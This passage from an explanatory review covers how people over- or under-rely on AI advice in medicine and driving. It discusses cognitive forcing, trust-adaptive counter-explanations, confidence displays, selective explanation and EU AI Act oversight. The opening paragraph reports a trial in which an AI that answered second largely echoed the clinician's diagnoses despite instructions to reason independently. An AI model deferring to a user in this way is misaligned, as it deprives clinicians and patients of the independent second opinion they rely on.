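Having the clinician answer first can also bias the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI that went second tended to repeat the clinician's ideas, despite instructions to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the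 doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

Even if recording the doctor's answer first doesn't change accuracy, it shows when the AI has changed the doctor's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a change could trigger a second opinion from another person. They did not test this idea, and it would send many good changes for review along with the bad ones.

### Making people stop and think

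To make people think harder, an interface can interrupt a quick decision by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait for the advice or ask for it. This is called cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such interruptions in 2021 and found that people followed wrong advice less often than they did with ordinary explanations. But people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably reject those designs.

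Forcing people to think also takes time. A ten-second pause on each of 60 scans would add ten minutes to a radiologist's day. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a missed cancer, but staff could learn to look away until the pause ends.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested ways to make people engage with an AI's advice about meals for managing diabetes. Each of 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and then with one of six additions, such as a text explanation, the AI's level of confidence or questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion.

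The AI's answers alone were enough to mislead people. When a person had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the person had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative self-reliance was 0.54 and relative AI reliance was 0.42, so both had plenty of room to improve.

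Neither the reflective questions (p = 0.30) nor asking people to state their own confidence (p = 0.67) significantly improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that these additions took too much effort. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. But a question can only prompt people to think again, and someone who doesn't know how a food affects blood sugar may reach the same wrong answer.

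### Matching the explanation to the person's trust

People who distrust a good system may need reasons to listen to it, while people who trust it too much may need reasons to doubt it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built an assistant that changed its explanations to suit each user's level of trust. They tested it on lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing artificial patient cases.

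For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers assigned 30 lay people or 20 doctors to each version of the assistant. Working alone, the lay people got 67% of the questions right and the doctors 74%. Most of the tests used a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

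Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When doctors had initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave a supporting explanation when trust was 4 or below. When trust was above 8, it kept its recommendation but added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the recommendation might be wrong. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis and then describe another possible cause of the symptoms.

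When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. These results are more useful than a finding that people liked the assistant, because they are about behaviour.

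The abstract gives a larger figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance. This is the best result for supporting explanations across the three settings, and it applies only when trust was low. The measure adds the rates of underreliance and overreliance, so it can reach 200%. The figure does not mean that people made 38% fewer mistakes overall.

Showing a supporting explanation every time worked less well than showing it only when trust was low, and made the doctors less accurate. This suggests that the assistant's success depended on the timing of its explanations as well as their content. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before submitting their final answer, which may have helped.

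A pause can reduce overreliance even without an explanation. In another test on the science questions, people with high trust relied on the AI more appropriately when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer. People with low trust instead saw a ten-second message before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking. This did not help, perhaps because it gave them no new reason to believe the answer.

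Srinivasan and Thomason also tried their method with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and two groups of 30 lay people. The model answered each science question ten times, and its most common answer became the recommendation. When trust was high, people also saw the reasoning behind the other answer if the model had reached it at least once, and overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance from 65.1% to 44.4%.

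This method of producing counter-explanations addresses a weakness of the written rationales about moles, which gave reasons only for the classifier's label. It included reasons for doubt only when the model's answers to the same question differed. If models' answers vary more often on questions they get wrong, readers would get a warning when it was most useful. A model that makes the same mistake all ten times would still produce no warning.

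The researchers randomly assigned people to an assistant but not to a level of trust, which the assistant's earlier explanations could change. The low-trust moments may therefore have come from different kinds of people in different groups, and one very distrustful participant could supply many of them. The groups were also small, especially the groups of doctors.

The method also needs information that is hard to get outside an experiment. Few doctors would rate their trust after every patient, and they often don't learn the correct diagnosis until much later, if at all. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier answers and results, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.5), and none of their methods was good at spotting very low or high trust.

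High trust is sometimes justified. If an AI is much better than its user at a task, encouraging doubt could do more harm than good. Ideally, an assistant would respond to the gap between the user's trust and the AI's actual performance.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Besides giving counter-explanations in words, a system can express doubt with numbers. Khanna and colleagues concluded that probabilities made medical students more susceptible to misleading reasons, although they had expected the opposite. The table shows the average share of points that students assigned to the right drug.

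| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One drug and reasons | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and reasons | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw one drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation makes an uncertain recommendation seem certain. They may be right, but judging by the paper's standard errors, a difference this large between the two drops would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

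Students who saw probabilities also remained more accurate when the AI was wrong. Even with reasons added, they scored 11.6%, slightly above the 10.4% for students who saw one drug without reasons. Probabilities seem to have helped students somewhat, and reasons removed part of that benefit. A developer who read only about the 6.6-point loss might remove the probabilities and make overreliance worse.

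Part of the protection may have come from seeing a second drug rather than from seeing the probabilities. When GPT-4o's first choice was wrong, its second was sometimes likely to be right, and students could assign points to it. The experiment had no group that saw two drugs without probabilities, so it can't separate these effects.

When GPT-4o was right, however, students who saw reasons were 3.9 points less accurate with probabilities than without them. Because GPT-4o was usually right, showing a single drug with reasons produced the best average score. A hospital might still prefer probabilities if following a wrong prescription would do much more harm than missing a right one.

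Probabilities would help more if they reliably fell when the AI was wrong, but GPT-4o's hardly did. In a later analysis, the researchers found that it was right 74.4% of the time in the roughly half of cases where its confidence exceeded 85%. Based on its overall accuracy, it must have been right about 72% of the time in the rest. A student who took high confidence as a strong sign of accuracy would have been misled even without an explanation.

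In the diabetes experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence beside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), while their average trust barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.0. The evidence is limited because this group had only 18 people, and no other group answered a third time with nothing added. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether text or pictures improved accuracy, but it consistently reports that confidence levels did.

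### Explaining only some of the time

If explanations help some people and mislead others, they could be shown selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate two ways of doing this. One policy explained a recommendation only when the AI's confidence exceeded 85%, and the other gave explanations only to students whose initial answers were less accurate than the median.

Explaining everything is estimated to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, and the selective policies by 4.4 and 4.7 points. But those larger gains apply only to the cases or people that receive explanations, and the rest gain nothing compared with having no explanations. The last column averages the gains over all cases or people.

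| Policy | Gain where explanations appear | Share receiving them | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 3.3 points | 100% | 3.3 points |
| Only when the AI is confident | 4.4 points | 52% | 2.3 points |
| Only for less skilled students | 4.7 points | 50% | 2.4 points |

Both selective policies would do worse than explaining everything, according to the researchers' own figures. Withholding explanations from all skilled students would deprive many who benefit from them. Skilled students who were confident in their initial answers gained a net 2.3 points, while those who were less sure lost 0.7. Withholding explanations only from the less sure group might help, but these differences come from an exploratory analysis and need to be tested in a new experiment.

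The dollar figures are even less reliable. Khanna and colleagues value universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year and the policy for less skilled users at $2.59 billion. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per error, citing a study of US malpractice claims. On those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 percentage points would prevent 16.5 million errors and save about $182 billion, a hundred times their estimate for universal explanations.

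Even with the multiplication corrected, the estimate would not be credible, because it applies the answers of 257 medical students in China, who were choosing drugs, to diagnoses by doctors around the world. It also treats every error as equally serious. Nobody has tried either policy on real users, who might come to take a missing explanation as a warning.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Khanna and colleagues, calls for enough transparency that deployers can understand a high-risk system's output and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations and professionals that use a system, such as hospitals, not their patients. The quoted wording sets this goal without requiring a written rationale for every recommendation, although Khanna and colleagues describe universal explanation as the Act's approach.

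Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. A fluent rationale that makes doctors accept more wrong diagnoses would work against that aim, even if it made the system look more transparent. The two articles seem to leave room for selective explanations, as long as users have the information they need to judge the output. For instance, a hospital could give doctors the system's error rates and known weaknesses without giving a rationale for each diagnosis.

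### What should a car say, and to whom?

Few of these methods would work for someone in a moving car. A driver can't record an independent judgement before the car brakes, and a ten-second pause would be dangerous when the driver has to take over. Designers instead have to decide when the car speaks, how much it says and what it shows. The table lists the main recommendations that the driving experiments might support.

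| Design choice | Main evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason before the car acts | Passengers trusted the car more than when it explained afterwards | Trust ratings |
| Keep urgent messages short | Drivers steered about 1.5 seconds sooner with a short message than with a two-part one | Behaviour |
| Explain more in risky moments | Passengers preferred this to constant explanations | Preference |
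| Name hazards specifically if the car recognises them reliably | Passengers were no more anxious than with vague messages unless errors were frequent | Ratings of feelings |
| Show supervising drivers what the car has detected | Drivers felt more aware, but did not reliably take over more often | Ratings and behaviour |

The recommendation to explain early comes mainly from a study by Du and colleagues in which passengers could not take control. Explaining early also makes sense for drivers, because an explanation is little use once the hazard has passed. But a car can explain in advance only what it has already detected.

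Short messages have the most direct behavioural support, though the case for them isn't settled. The drivers tested by Koo and colleagues kept to the road best with a longer message, but their car braked automatically. In Wang's 2024 experiment, drivers had to avoid the hazard themselves, and they steered later after a two-part message. A short message is probably safer when the driver must act, and a fuller one may be acceptable when the car is already acting.

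Passengers' preferences about explanations deserve more weight than drivers' do. It is reasonable to design explanations to make passengers comfortable, provided the company doesn't use vague messages to hide a weakness in the system. For a driver supervising the car, noticing a failure matters more than comfort.

Letting passengers ask questions could avoid the need to choose one level of detail for everyone. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people videos of driving that included crashes and near-crashes. The participants asked more than 300 questions. They wanted to know what state the car was in and what self-driving cars can do, and they challenged some of the car's decisions.

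In a second experiment, with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues found that those who received a preset explanation and answers to their own questions understood the car's decisions better than those who got only answers or no explanation. This suggests that a car should offer a basic explanation without waiting for a question, then let passengers ask for more. Participants watched recordings of human drivers but believed they were watching an autonomous vehicle. The experiment measured understanding, so it can't show whether passengers would rely on a real car more appropriately.

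A driver taking back control has no time for such a conversation, so anything beyond the hazard and the action needed can wait until the car is safe. A supervising driver needs a display they can check at a glance. These recommendations are based on what each person has to do, but none of the driving experiments described here gave the same messages to people in different roles and compared the results.
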